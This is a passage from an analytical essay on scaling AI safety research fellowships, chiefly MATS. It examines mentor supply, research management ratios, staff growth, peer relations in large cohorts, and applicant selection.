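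These sums also leave out what mentors get in return. Some fellows do work that the mentor would otherwise have done, and mentors often listed progress on their own projects among the benefits of taking part. On average, they thought their mentoring skills had improved by 18%. If a fellow speeds up the mentor's research enough, the mentor gets as much research done as they would have without the fellow, or even more. A few mentors indicated that without MATS they would have mentored for another program, in which case MATS did not reduce the time they spent on research.

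Losing research time to mentoring matters most for the people whose research is most valuable. Kidd said in the interview that Evan Hubinger, the only mentor in MATS's first trial, did not have time to mentor in the next program. Persuading such a researcher to mentor three fellows is worthwhile only if the fellows eventually contribute more than the research the mentor would otherwise have done.

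### The quality of added mentors

MATS grew without giving each mentor more fellows by finding more mentors. This avoids diluting mentorship only if the new mentors are nearly as good as the old ones. MATS accepted 100% of prospective mentors in Summer 2022 and only 27% for Winter 2026, which at first glance suggests it has become much choosier.

But an acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as on the program's standards. Suppose seven excellent mentors apply to a new program and it accepts them all. A few years later it accepts 54 out of 200 applicants, or 27%. If 40 of the 200 are as good as the original seven, at least 14 of the new mentors are worse, even though the program now rejects most applicants. If 80 are that good, the program could fill all 54 places at the same acceptance rate without lowering its standards.

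Ratings of individual mentors are more useful, and MATS has described how it used them to choose mentors for Winter 2024-25. The 87 applicants wanted 223 fellows in total, for a cohort of 80. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, with a median of four advisers per applicant. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, along with some who scored between 5 and 7 and would make the research more varied. It also used the ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor got, and for returning mentors it considered feedback from fellows and research managers.

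MATS chose these cut-offs partly to end up with 80 fellows. With the same applicants, a larger cohort would have meant lower cut-offs or more fellows for the top-rated mentors. The marginal mentor at 80 fellows may already have scored below 7, although MATS accepted such people for variety and not just to fill places. The ratings also depend on the advisers' judgment, and one commenter on MATS's account objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the process without knowing who the advisers were. Some researchers think that MATS's mentor selection favors tractable problems over the most important ones.

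Kidd, who oversees this process, has described good mentors as "a scarce group" with a high barrier to entry, and says many of the applicants MATS rejects as fellows are "very proficient researchers or engineers". In the interview, Kidd said that MATS tries to make the selection of fellows "something like a service to mentors". For example, if a mentor wants applicants to do a particular research task, MATS can hire contractors or build an automated system to screen the results. This approach makes sense if mentors are harder to replace than fellows.

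Kidd's view is consistent with 87 people offering to take almost three times as many fellows as MATS had places for, because people who are willing to mentor are not necessarily good at it. MATS turned down many of those who offered. Supply also varies by field, so a program can have too many would-be mentors overall and still be unable to grow in the areas it prioritizes. For Summer 2023, MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring.

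The more recent growth gives more reason for concern. The number of mentors rose 75%, from 57 in Summer 2025 to about 100 in Summer 2026. Kidd estimated that mentor applications grow by about 50% a year. At that pace, MATS would have had to raise its mentor acceptance rate by about a sixth. But applications may have grown faster than usual, since MATS had just held its first open application round for mentors. In January, Kidd said 50 to 60 mentors had signed up for the summer, so up to half of the final number may have joined later, or the final count may include more co-mentors.

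MATS is also drawing on a growing share of the field. Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical AI safety researchers at around 500 in early 2024, so 23 mentors were equivalent to about 5% of them. If the field has grown by 25% a year, the rate Kidd cites, it had around 870 technical researchers by the summer of 2026, and 100 mentors would be equivalent to about 11%. The comparison is loose because some mentors work on policy. But as long as MATS recruits mentors faster than the field grows, it will probably have to accept less experienced mentors, unless many established researchers who used to decline start agreeing to mentor.

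Past fellows are one source of new mentors. For example, Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus, was mentoring in Winter 2023-24. If enough fellows become good mentors within two or three years, a larger cohort now makes it easier to run a larger one later. In that case, mentor time limits how fast a program can grow more than how big it can eventually get.

A less experienced mentor may also be better for a particular fellow. Someone who spends four hours a week with one fellow could easily teach them more than a famous researcher who sees them for an hour in a group. To decide whether to add a mentor, MATS needs to know whether that person's first fellow would gain more than an existing mentor's next one, so a mentor who is well below average can still be worth adding.

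### Research on scaling up supervision

Universities have faced a similar problem with undergraduate research. In a course, one professor can lead a whole class through a project, while in an apprenticeship a student works closely with a researcher. *Effects of Scaling Up Apprentice-Style Research* (2023) describes the Community College to PhD (CC2PhD) Scholars Program, which tried to combine the two. Each student still had one-to-one mentoring, but a small team wrote a mentoring curriculum and taught research methods workshops for all the pairs.

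The researchers interviewed and surveyed seven former mentors and six former students about these shared resources. Participants said the resources saved time, helped them manage their time, influenced what they discussed in meetings, and helped both new mentors and new students. The resources also made mentors more willing to volunteer.

This last result may be the most relevant to AI safety fellowships, which often depend on unpaid mentors. If better support persuades more good researchers to mentor, a program can grow without asking more of its current mentors. Help for new mentors could matter too, since 16 of the 23 mentors in MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort were new to the program. MATS already runs workshops and seminars for the whole cohort, similar to CC2PhD's.

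However, the study provides little evidence about how many fellows a mentor can handle, because CC2PhD kept mentoring one-to-one. It had no comparison group without the shared resources, and it relied on the impressions of 13 people instead of measuring the quality of the students' research. MATS fellows are also more advanced than most community college students, and a standard curriculum is less likely to help with a problem that nobody has solved.

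MATS could use its own records to follow the same mentor through several cohorts and see whether fellows did worse when the mentor had more of them. Comparing large streams with small ones would be misleading, because MATS gives more fellows to the mentors it rates highly, so fellows in large streams might do better despite getting less attention. It would be even better to assign a place at random when two mentors both want another fellow and MATS can't decide between them, and later compare how the fellows already in each stream did.

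## Research managers and the work of running a larger program

Much of the help a fellow needs from week to week doesn't require a senior researcher. A mentor who sees the fellow for an hour a week may not notice that a project is falling behind or that two collaborators have fallen out. At MATS, the research manager watches for these problems, helps with planning and career questions, and tells the mentor how the fellow is doing. The mentor judges the research itself, including whether the results hold up and what to try next.

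GovAI splits the work similarly. According to its 2026 job posting *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, supervisors have the main responsibility for feedback on a fellow's work, while research managers make sure fellows set clear goals and get support with their projects and job search.

### One fellow's week

Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* gives a first-hand account of research management in MATS's London office in 2025, mostly during the extension phase. Holmes met with each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They talked about the fellow's progress and well-being, looked for flaws in the next experiment, set goals for the coming week and worked out what the fellow needed to ask the mentor.

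Holmes then spent about another hour on each fellow, though this varied a lot from week to week. That time might go to commenting on a draft, helping with a job application or sorting out a problem with computing access. Holmes also tidied the meeting notes for the mentor and took out anything sensitive. A fellow whose mentor offered an hour a week could therefore get more of the manager's time than the mentor's.

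A manager can be useful without understanding the research in depth. Holmes found that just asking about priorities or a collaboration often helped. But Holmes also warned that a manager who is too supportive and not critical enough early on can let a fellow run uninformative experiments. Holmes had to make a conscious effort to push back.

### From optional coaching to research management

In Summer 2023, MATS had five Scholar Support coaches, and fellows chose whether to see them. Of the 60 fellows, 49 did, for an average of 3.4 hours each, or less than half an hour a week over the eight-week research phase. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made it hard to spot a problem that affected a whole stream.

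Mentors help decide which fellows continue to the extension, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from them. Keeping coaches separate from mentors let fellows tell a coach about a weakness without worrying that it would count against them.

MATS tried a different arrangement with the fellows mentored by Ethan Perez in the autumn 2023 extension phase. A staff member met each fellow every week, whether or not they had asked for help, and wrote a weekly report on their progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez. Perez told MATS that these notes provided almost all the value of individual check-ins with the fellows. MATS made this its main form of support in Winter 2023-24, when one manager could follow all of a mentor's fellows. It planned to share information with mentors only if the fellow agreed.

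### What fellows and mentors thought it was worth

At the end of that winter program, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows and mentors how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as research management, and how many extra productive hours they had gained from research management over the ten weeks.

| | Median value | Mean value | Median hours gained | Mean hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
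| Fellows | $1,000 | $1,711 | 10 | 21 |
| Mentors | $3,000 | $5,900 | 4 | 8.9 |

The mentors' higher valuations don't show that they benefited more. Rocket and colleagues point out that mentors tend to earn more than fellows, many of whom are students, so mentors may put a higher price on the same hour.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Ten hours is 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week, yet the median fellow also reported accomplishing 10% more because of research management. Perhaps managers steered fellows toward better uses of their time, which would raise output without adding hours, or perhaps people can't estimate such things well. Either way, the survey is better evidence that fellows liked the service than of how much it changed their research.

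MATS had asked users of Scholar Support similar questions in Summer 2023. The median user valued it at $750 and gained eight hours over eight weeks, so the gain per week was the same under both systems. Fellows were equally likely to recommend either one, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10. The change seems to have helped mentors more than fellows, since mentors had previously had little contact with the coaches. One mentor said that the research manager noticed small problems and signs of dissatisfaction that the mentor would have noticed much later, if at all.

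The responses add up to a total value of about $184,000, with $96,000 from fellows and $88,000 from about 15 mentors. If the 63 fellows had needed one manager for every nine, seven managers working full time for ten weeks at $65 an hour (MATS advertised $48 to $82 in 2025) would have cost $182,000 in wages. So the people who used research management valued it at roughly what it would have cost. This comparison leaves out overheads, but also any benefit to the field from better research.

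Every mentor who answered said they could have done some of this work themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support than the research manager did.

Research managers could also let a program admit more fellows per mentor, though the survey suggests that this effect was small. The responding mentors gained about 130 productive hours in total. If a fellow needs three hours of a mentor's time a week for ten weeks, those hours are enough for about four more fellows. The effect could be larger in streams where mentors would otherwise have to turn people away.

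Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager, made a more optimistic calculation in a hiring post for MATS. Fellows estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done on average, so a manager with six fellows would add about as much work as one extra fellow. Filan thought it plausible but not obvious that the estimates could be taken at face value. If each fellow instead gained 21 hours, the mean from Winter 2023-24, six fellows would together gain only about a third of one fellow's work.

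The difference matters for how a program spends its money. A manager paid $155,000 a year, the middle of the range MATS now advertises in Berkeley, costs about $30,000 over ten weeks, roughly the same as the stipend and compute for one Autumn 2026 fellow. If a manager adds as much work as a fellow, hiring one looks better than admitting another fellow, who would also need housing and a mentor. If a manager adds only a third as much, the extra fellow looks better, especially since that person might go on to work in the field.

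Averages also hide large differences between fellows. One experienced researcher working alone didn't think most of the meetings were a good use of time. A fellow who commented on Filan's post said their research manager had more than doubled their productivity and that they could have been miserable without one.

### How many fellows one manager can serve

A manager's span of control is the number of people they look after. A research manager's span depends on how many hours a week they have for fellows and how many hours each fellow takes.

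The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) recorded its research managers' hours in unusual detail for the fellowship it ran in Cambridge, England, in 2023. Each fellow had a mentor who knew the subject and a research manager who oversaw the project. The managers did more before the program than MATS's do, because ERA admitted people who didn't yet have a mentor. They helped select fellows, refined their proposals and looked for suitable mentors. Refining the proposal alone took two to five hours per fellow.

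During the program, a manager spent between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week on each fellow. Meeting the fellow took an hour, and preparing took half an hour. Feedback on drafts took up to another half hour, discussions of ideas and careers up to an hour, and chance conversations and messages up to an hour and a half.

Research managers can't spend their whole week managing fellows' research. In *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs a fellowship in Massachusetts, sets aside 0.7 of a full-time job for research management. In a 40-hour week, that is 28 hours, so one manager could support 18 fellows at 1.5 hours each, nine at three hours, or six at 4.5 hours.

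Most actual ratios fall within that range. The figures below come from staff numbers, Filan's post and job postings, including GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* and MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025).

| Program | Date | Fellows per manager |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, optional coaching | Summer 2023 | 12 |
| MATS, extension phase | 2024 | 8–18, inferred |
| MATS, job posting | April 2025 | 8–10 |
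| MATS, Filan's example | – | about 6 |
| MATS, teams of four managers | December 2025 | 5–16 |
| GovAI | February 2026 | about 15 |
| GovAI | September 2026 | 10–15 |
| MATS, whole staff | November 2026 | 7–8, estimated |

The 2024 row gives a wide range because the extension had 36 fellows, about 45% of them in London, where MATS had the equivalent of two full-time research managers. Each manager had eight fellows if they looked after only those in London, or 18 if they looked after everyone. All the fellows got regular research management from someone, and they found it more helpful than in the main program, partly because their mentors were less involved. But some wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks", and less experienced fellows weren't sure how to use a manager.

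The last row is based on the 28 people MATS listed as research managers on its staff page in November 2026. If the autumn cohort was as large as the summer one, and three quarters of the summer fellows were in the extension, those managers had about 210 fellows, or 7.5 each. The ratio would be higher if fellows from earlier cohorts were still in the extension, and lower if the three more people listed among the managers without a job title do the same work.

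GovAI's managers each manage more fellows than most MATS managers do. GovAI's fellows may still be supported as well, because their supervisors may do more or the fellows may need less help. ERA's fellows differed a lot in how much they valued their managers, and ERA thought this depended on the mentor's availability, the manager's knowledge of the subject and how much support each fellow wanted.

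A research manager's workload also depends on the number of mentors. In April 2025, MATS expected each research manager to work with one to four mentors, or three to five in governance. A manager whose nine fellows share one mentor reports to one person. At the Summer 2026 ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, nine fellows would have seven or eight mentors, although mentors who share a stream might need only one report. Recruiting more mentors can therefore protect each mentor's time while giving research managers more people to coordinate.

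### Why managers need managers

The number of research managers has to rise roughly in line with the number of fellows unless each fellow gets less attention, because a weekly meeting takes as long in a cohort of 120 as in a cohort of 30. The managers also need someone to train them and help with difficult cases. MATS's senior research managers start with three or four managers each, and their teams support 20 to 64 fellows. The senior managers meet each of their managers weekly, track whether fellows complete their milestones and tell the program's directors which projects are in trouble.

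Suppose each manager has nine fellows, each senior manager leads up to four managers, and every four senior managers need someone above them. A program with 120 fellows needs 14 managers, four senior managers and one director, or 19 people. With 240 fellows it needs 27 managers, seven senior managers, two people above them and one at the top, or 37. Doubling the number of fellows almost doubles the staff. For every three managers who work directly with fellows, there is about one person in the layers above them, and this ratio stays roughly constant as the program grows.

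Senior managers can keep some fellows of their own, so the extra layer of management requires fewer extra staff. Holmes did this with half as many fellows as before, and spent less than half the week on direct research management. Holmes spent much of the rest managing other managers, helping to hire and train them, and running a weekly session where the London team discussed difficult cases anonymously. Holmes also organized events, set up catering and looked for new offices. Holmes found this internal work less rewarding than working with fellows, though some of it may have had more impact.

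A larger program also needs better records. A handful of staff who share an office can remember who is working on what, but MATS now has managers in two countries, and fellows may move from one country to the other for the extension. In 2024, new fellows began building on the research of an earlier fellow they didn't know, and MATS later regretted that its managers hadn't introduced them sooner. The next year it made its operations director responsible for a staff wiki, databases and a project management system.

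### The growth of MATS's staff

MATS had eight full-time staff when its latest cohort had 60 fellows. In November 2026 it listed about 70 people, not counting its board, so its staff grew about ninefold while its cohorts doubled.

That comparison makes the growth in staff look more excessive than it was, because MATS now runs more cohorts a year and keeps fellows for longer. Including extensions, the Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24 cohorts averaged roughly 40 fellows in the program at a time, or five per staff member. With three cohorts of 120 a year, MATS would now have about 220 to 350 at a time, or three to five per staff member. The 2023 figure of eight staff may also leave out part-time staff. Even so, there is no sign that MATS needs fewer staff per fellow now that it is larger.

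Many of the new staff do work that research managers or executives used to share, or that MATS didn't do at all. Besides the 28 research managers, the staff page lists about ten people in operations, five who look after fellows' well-being and community, three who manage computing, and others responsible for hiring, finance and security. Filan used to help select mentors as well as manage fellows. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* advertises a job running that selection process three or four times a year.

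Specialists like these should leave research managers more time for fellows, but they are an expense that a smaller program might not have. Other fellowships are also adding staff quickly. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative planned to double its cohort size and quadruple its team in 2026, and to run more cohorts a year. ERA sought a director of operations as it expanded to two summer fellowships, and Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR.

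These programs may struggle to find enough good managers. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours and based partly on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". It explains that the job requires some familiarity with AI safety research as well as management experience and strong interpersonal skills. In Winter 2023-24, 40% of mentors who worked with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Some of ERA's fellows also complained that their managers were too junior.

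MATS has raised its pay. The hourly rates it advertised in 2025 come to about $100,000 to $171,000 for a full year, while its *Research Manager* (2026) lists $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley. MATS looks for two to five years' experience in areas such as research, mentoring or project management, and hires on a rolling basis for future cohorts.

Growth also takes experienced managers away from fellows. MATS's chief of staff, interim scientific director and residency lead are all former research managers. Holmes left for a research management job at the UK's AI Security Institute. After each departure or promotion, a new manager has to learn the job, often while looking after a full set of fellows.

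## Peer relations in a large cohort and ways to divide it

A program can hire more staff as it grows, but fellows still have only ten or twelve weeks to get to know each other. In a larger cohort, each fellow has more possible collaborators but will get to know a smaller share of them.

A cohort of N fellows contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 1,953 for 63 fellows and 7,140 for 120. Nearly doubling the cohort therefore multiplies the pairs by 3.7. The number of relationships that form depends on how many people each fellow has time for. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows at the start and end of the Winter 2023-24 MATS program how many AI safety professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice. The median increase was five. If all five were other fellows, they made up 8% of the 63-person cohort and would make up 4% of a cohort of 120. The real share was probably lower,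 because the question also covered people outside MATS.

If every fellow forms five such ties within the cohort, 63 fellows form about 160 pairs and 120 fellows form 300, so the number of relationships grows only as fast as the cohort. A larger cohort mainly gives fellows more choice about whom to get to know, which helps when a fellow needs someone with a skill that one fellow in 50 has.

| Fellows | Possible pairs | Five people as a share of the others | Chance that someone else has the skill |
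|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 465 | 17% | 45% |
| 63 | 1,953 | 8% | 71% |
| 120 | 7,140 | 4% | 91% |
| 240 | 28,680 | 2% | 99% |

The chance that at least one other fellow has the skill rises by 20 percentage points when the cohort grows from 63 to 120, but by only 8 more when it doubles again. The fellow also has to find that person, and someone who talks to 30 others has a 45% chance of meeting one with the skill, however large the cohort is. A searchable list of fellows' skills, or a research manager who makes introductions, is therefore more useful in a larger cohort.

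### How well fellows know each other

A fellow can meet almost everyone in a fairly large cohort. The Winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows, according to MATS (2026). One of them, Boyd Kane, set out to know every fellow working in Berkeley. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), Kane recalls learning nearly all their names by the third week and chatting briefly with almost everyone. This took some effort, and Kane recommends spending about two weeks before the program memorizing names and faces with flashcards. Longer conversations are harder to fit in. In a cohort of 120, spending half an hour with each of the other fellows would take about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

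Even a casual acquaintance can save a fellow a lot of time. Kane would have pursued two ideas if fellows hadn't mentioned over dinner that other researchers were already working on them. The more people at dinner, the more likely that one of them knows about overlapping work.

In MATS's early cohorts, fellows valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. Of the 72 alumni of its first four programs who answered a MATS survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. About 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, but 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey listed, and 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators. None of these cohorts had more than 60 fellows, so a small cohort doesn't guarantee that everyone finds people to work with. Fewer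 than half of the alumni responded to the survey, and those who had made few connections may have been less likely to respond.

In 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni, mostly from cohorts of 80 to 98. Of these, 24 said professional connections from the program had helped them, compared with 32 who credited better skills and 30 who credited a stronger résumé. This might mean that peers matter less in larger cohorts, but the two surveys asked different questions, and alumni can value their peers for reasons other than career connections.

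When MATS asked fellows how many potential collaborators they had gained, the median was six in Summer 2023 and five in Winter 2023-24. Those cohorts were nearly the same size, with 60 and 63 fellows, so comparing them doesn't show how growth affects the number. Asking a cohort of 120 the same question would be much more informative, especially if MATS counted other fellows separately from outside researchers.

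Overall satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring peer relations, because people can make fewer friends in a program and still be just as happy with it if the teaching or the food has improved. Leaf, which runs courses for teenagers, roughly doubled its summer program to 367 students in 2025 and reports that feedback and outcomes were comparable to the previous year's. But its students spent only five hours a week on the course for five weeks.

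The venue also affects how well fellows get to know each other. In Winter 2023-24, most fellows lived and worked at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley with shared indoor and outdoor spaces. Kane, who had a good experience in early 2026, attributes a large part of it to being there and writes that future cohorts will be elsewhere. If the Summer 2026 fellows know each other less well than those of the previous winter, the move could be as much the cause as the 33 extra people.

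### What happens to shared events

At the end of the Winter 2023-24 program, fellows gave ten-minute talks on their projects at a symposium. MATS held it over two days so that nobody had to choose between simultaneous talks. If every fellow gave a separate talk, 63 fellows would need ten and a half hours and 120 would need 20.

MATS has since changed the format. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a symposium with ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects. In Winter 2026, several teams gave talks and every fellow contributed to at least one of the 54 posters. A poster session can fit many more projects into one day, and visitors can spend longer on those that interest them. However, fellows no longer hear a talk on every project, so they are less likely to discover a connection with work they wouldn't have sought out.

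Visits to other organizations are harder to scale, because the number of hosts doesn't grow with the cohort. Fellows in Winter 2023-24 were less satisfied with a lunch at FAR Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley, because there were so many fellows for each person working there. A dinner at another office, Constellation, had the same problem to a lesser degree. At 120 fellows, the ratio would be nearly twice as high. Kane also noticed that fellows tended to huddle together at outside events. MATS could send them in smaller groups, but the hosts would have to spend more evenings hosting.

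MATS can more easily expand its help with social life and personal problems. An earlier version of its *Program Overview* mentions one full-time community manager, and by January 2026 MATS had more than one. The community managers organize weekly parties, games or hikes, and fellows arrange their own trips and meals. This variety gives a fellow who dislikes large parties a better chance of finding a few people with similar tastes.

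### Smaller groups within a cohort

Streams already divide a cohort into groups with a shared research interest, while keeping a common pool of fellows, speakers and staff. They take mentors' time but little extra money. Kane's stream, Team Shard, met every Thursday to discuss results, and hiked, exercised and had lunch together. Kane thought the group was unusually close for a MATS stream.

Streams average perhaps two or three fellows, so many are too small to provide much of a peer group. The megastream is an exception, and some of its project teams meet daily without their mentors. A fellow who works alone with a mentor depends much more on the rest of the cohort.

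Experimental evidence from business suggests that groups somewhat larger than most streams can be useful. In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Jing Cai and Adam Szeidl (2018) randomly assigned the managers of 2,820 young Chinese firms either to groups of about ten that met monthly for a year or to no group. The meetings raised revenue by about 8%, and firms assigned to groups with better peers grew faster. The experiment didn't compare groups of ten with groups of 100, and firm managers differ from new researchers, but it shows that people can benefit from regular meetings with a few peers they didn't choose.

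MATS tried something similar in Winter 2023-24, when fellows met weekly in random groups to discuss AI strategy. One fellow said the groups had led them to talk with more of the cohort than they otherwise would have. However, 57% would have preferred fewer discussions, and MATS planned to make the next cohort's groups opt-in. Opt-in groups would save time for people who didn't find the discussions useful, but the fellows who would mix least on their own are probably the least likely to sign up.

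Streams can also duplicate administrative work. MATS let each stream review its own applicants until Summer 2026, when it centralized the review. Mentors still influence selection because streams rank the finalists.

### Berkeley, London and remote work

Separate sites divide a cohort more thoroughly than streams do. If MATS split 120 fellows equally between Berkeley and London, each fellow would share a site with 59 others instead of 119. In practice, most fellows go to Berkeley.

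A second site lets fellows work near a mentor in the UK and lets MATS place people who can't get a US visa. All the fellows still share one application process, one reputation and an online network. But the program needs a second office, more housing arrangements, and staff and events in both places. Some fellows in Berkeley also work away from the main group. MATS placed those working with the Alignment Research Center at its office, where they could expect to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with the center's other researchers or learning about their work.

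The groups change again in the extension phase. Kane estimates that about 60% of the Winter 2026 fellows who continued went to London, mostly those from outside the US. A fellow who got to know people in Berkeley during the main program may have to start again in London, although some of those people will have moved too.

A site also needs enough people who come in. In the 2024 extension, about 16 fellows signed up to work from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by several organizations. According to MATS, 58% worked there regularly, 25% came less often and 17% came rarely or never. That suggests about nine regulars from a cohort that once had 63 fellows. Fellows who were remote in the preceding main program made fewer professional connections than those on site, and people surveyed about the extension suggested doing more to help remote fellows meet others.

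The other people at LISA can partly make up for a small group. ARENA also runs its courses there, and participants in one recent round rated the value of being at LISA 9.7 out of 10. Many said they enjoyed the connections they made. However, a small group in a good office doesn't automatically become close. PIBBSS, a fellowship with about nine mentors that worked from LISA in 2024, listed cohort cohesion among the things it needed to improve.

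### More cohorts a year

Running cohorts more often lets a program train more people without putting them all together. A program with 240 places a year could divide them into cohorts in several ways.

| Arrangement | Others at the same site in the main program | Possible pairs at the same site, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two cohorts of 120, one site | 119 | 14,280 |
| Three cohorts of 80, one site | 79 | 9,480 |
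| Two cohorts of 120, each split between two sites | 59 | 7,080 |
| Three cohorts of 80, each split between two sites | 39 | 4,680 |

With three cohorts of 80, fellows have fewer peers to get to know and can choose from more start dates. The program has to repeat its admissions, introductions and symposium, though it can spread its fixed costs over the year. Staff also have less time between cohorts to recover and make changes. The Autumn 2026 MATS cohort finishes on December 4, and according to MATS the next one starts on January 19, 2027, about six and a half weeks later.

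MATS said it moved to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity for research and talent development. The move was not meant to make each cohort smaller, and the first year with three cohorts included MATS's largest. MATS still advertises "a close-knit cohort", which will be harder to provide if all three grow to 120.

Successive cohorts also overlap because of the extension. It usually begins about two weeks after the main program, so a Summer 2026 fellow who stays for six months will be there until about mid-March, overlapping with the whole autumn program and roughly two thirds of the winter one. If each cohort had 80 fellows and three quarters of them stayed for six months, a new winter fellow would have 79 people in their own cohort and about 120 from the previous two. Many of those 120 might be in another city, but the new fellow could still ask them for advice. MATS could therefore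 keep each cohort fairly small and still offer the benefits of a large network, provided that staff introduce people whose work is related, which they failed to do in one case in 2024.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* reports that ARENA runs three cohorts a year, each with about 25 participants. A cohort of that size has only 300 possible pairs, so everyone can easily meet. But ARENA trains only about 75 people a year, compared with more than 200 at MATS, and the proposal argues that ARENA's reliance on teaching assistants prevents it from growing much. A fourth cohort would add places without making the groups larger, but it would need as many teaching hours as each of the others.

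Y Combinator, which funds startups in batches and advises their founders, is a comparison on a larger scale. It had 414 companies in its winter 2022 batch and cut the following one to about 250. Y Combinator attributed the cut to the economic downturn and changes in venture funding, so it isn't clear evidence that the batches had become too big for founders to know each other. In 2025 it moved from two batches a year to four. More frequent batches let founders start closer to when they are ready, so this change isn't clear evidence about peer relations either.

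### New programs or larger ones

A program could double in size without reaching people who would never apply to it. Some can't relocate or work full time, or need more financial security than a short fellowship offers. Others think the program isn't meant for people like them. New programs could recruit specifically among startup founders, consultants, historians or open-source developers, or run in places far from the existing centers. They could also try different lengths and teaching methods without disrupting a program that already works.

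Another argument is that the first cohorts of a new program attract people who are willing to take risks, and such people may do particularly well in AI safety. For example, Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in Winter 2022-23 and went on to found Apollo Research, according to MATS. But the field was much smaller then, and it may have been easier to find a gap for a new organization. Comparing early and later cohorts across several fellowships would help test this argument, as long as the comparison accounted for changes in opportunities.

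Existing programs reach some of these people. SPAR is remote and part-time, and MATS occasionally makes exceptions for strong candidates who can't take part full time or in person. In Autumn 2026, MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations or build the field. A new track can attract a different group while using the same application system, office and staff. MATS has advertised a residency for up to 30 people a year, with three intakes and flexible start dates. Each intake would have only about ten people, so residents would have few peers if they were not part of a larger organization.

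An established program can also offer a reputation that a new one lacks. Kane found that being a MATS fellow created opportunities, and could find an author of almost any AI safety paper on the program's Slack. These advantages tend to grow as a program ages and trains more people. They also attract applicants who want a well-known name on their résumé, including some who might not apply to a new program aimed at their profession. A new program can gain some of these advantages by sharing an office or recruiting well-known mentors, but it starts without alumni.

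A new program would also compete with existing ones for some of the same people. One MATS fellow in Winter 2023-24 said they would otherwise have joined the Astra Fellowship, which Constellation was running at the same time. If a new program admits 30 fellows and 20 of them would have taken places elsewhere, it reaches only ten people whom other programs would have missed. The 20 places freed at those programs may go to applicants they would otherwise have narrowly rejected, in which case most of the new program's effect is the same as expanding the existing ones.

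Variety is therefore a reason to have more than one program. But whether the next $1 million or the next ten mentors should go to a new one depends on how many capable people the current programs fail to attract, and on whether a new program would reach them better than a new track or a remote option would. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many such people there are. A shortage of jobs for graduates doesn't settle whether to start a new program, because it would be a problem for any program that trained more people.

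Programs could learn a lot by asking everyone they accept where else they applied and what they would do if turned down. If most fellows in a new program had also applied to MATS, a larger MATS might have served them just as well. The case for a separate program would be much stronger if few of them had considered MATS.

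## Selection and the last fellow admitted

A program that adds places without attracting more applicants has to admit lower-ranked applicants, which lowers the average quality of its fellows if the ranking reflects quality. But if a program doubles its places while its applicants triple, it can be more selective than before, and its fellows may get stronger even as the cohort grows.

### Acceptance rates at MATS

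| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94, inferred | 31 | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2025, first stage | about 2,280, inferred | 98 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025, completed applications | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026, completed applications | 1,296 | 87 | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The 33% and 4.3% are MATS's own figures. The applicant numbers beside them are calculated from these percentages and the number of fellows, which was 31 in MATS's *Summer 2022* and 98 in MATS's figures for Summer 2025. Rocket and colleagues give the Winter 2023-24 figures. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the counts of completed applications, and its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the last row.

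Between 2022 and 2025, applications to MATS rose more than twentyfold while places roughly tripled, so MATS rejected a much larger share of applicants. The change between Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 is less clear. The acceptance rate fell from 6.7% to 5.7% of completed applications, but it rose from 4.3% when measured against everyone who started an application.

The second comparison may be fairer. MATS says that in 2024 some mentors asked applicants to spend up to ten hours on selection problems. For Summer 2026, MATS shortened the application so most people could finish in one or two hours. The 2,203 applicants therefore probably include many who would have dropped out of the older process. If so, the pool hardly grew that year, and most of the new places went to people further down the ranking.

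As with mentors, the acceptance rate also depends on who applies. Kairos thinks many of the extra applicants in SPAR's recent surge are weaker, and weaker applicants can lower the rate without changing who gets in.

### What doubling the cohort would do

A simple model shows how much the average fellow might suffer from growth. It assumes that

- applicants' performance, if they became fellows, would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve)
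- the program gives everyone a selection score that has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, where 0 would be useless and 1 perfect
- it admits the top scorers, and they all accept
- extra fellows don't change how well the others do.

If the program admits a share p of applicants, everyone above some cut-off score z gets in. Then

average fellow = 0.5 × φ(z)/p

last fellow = 0.5 × z

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. Both results are in standard deviations above the average applicant. About one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

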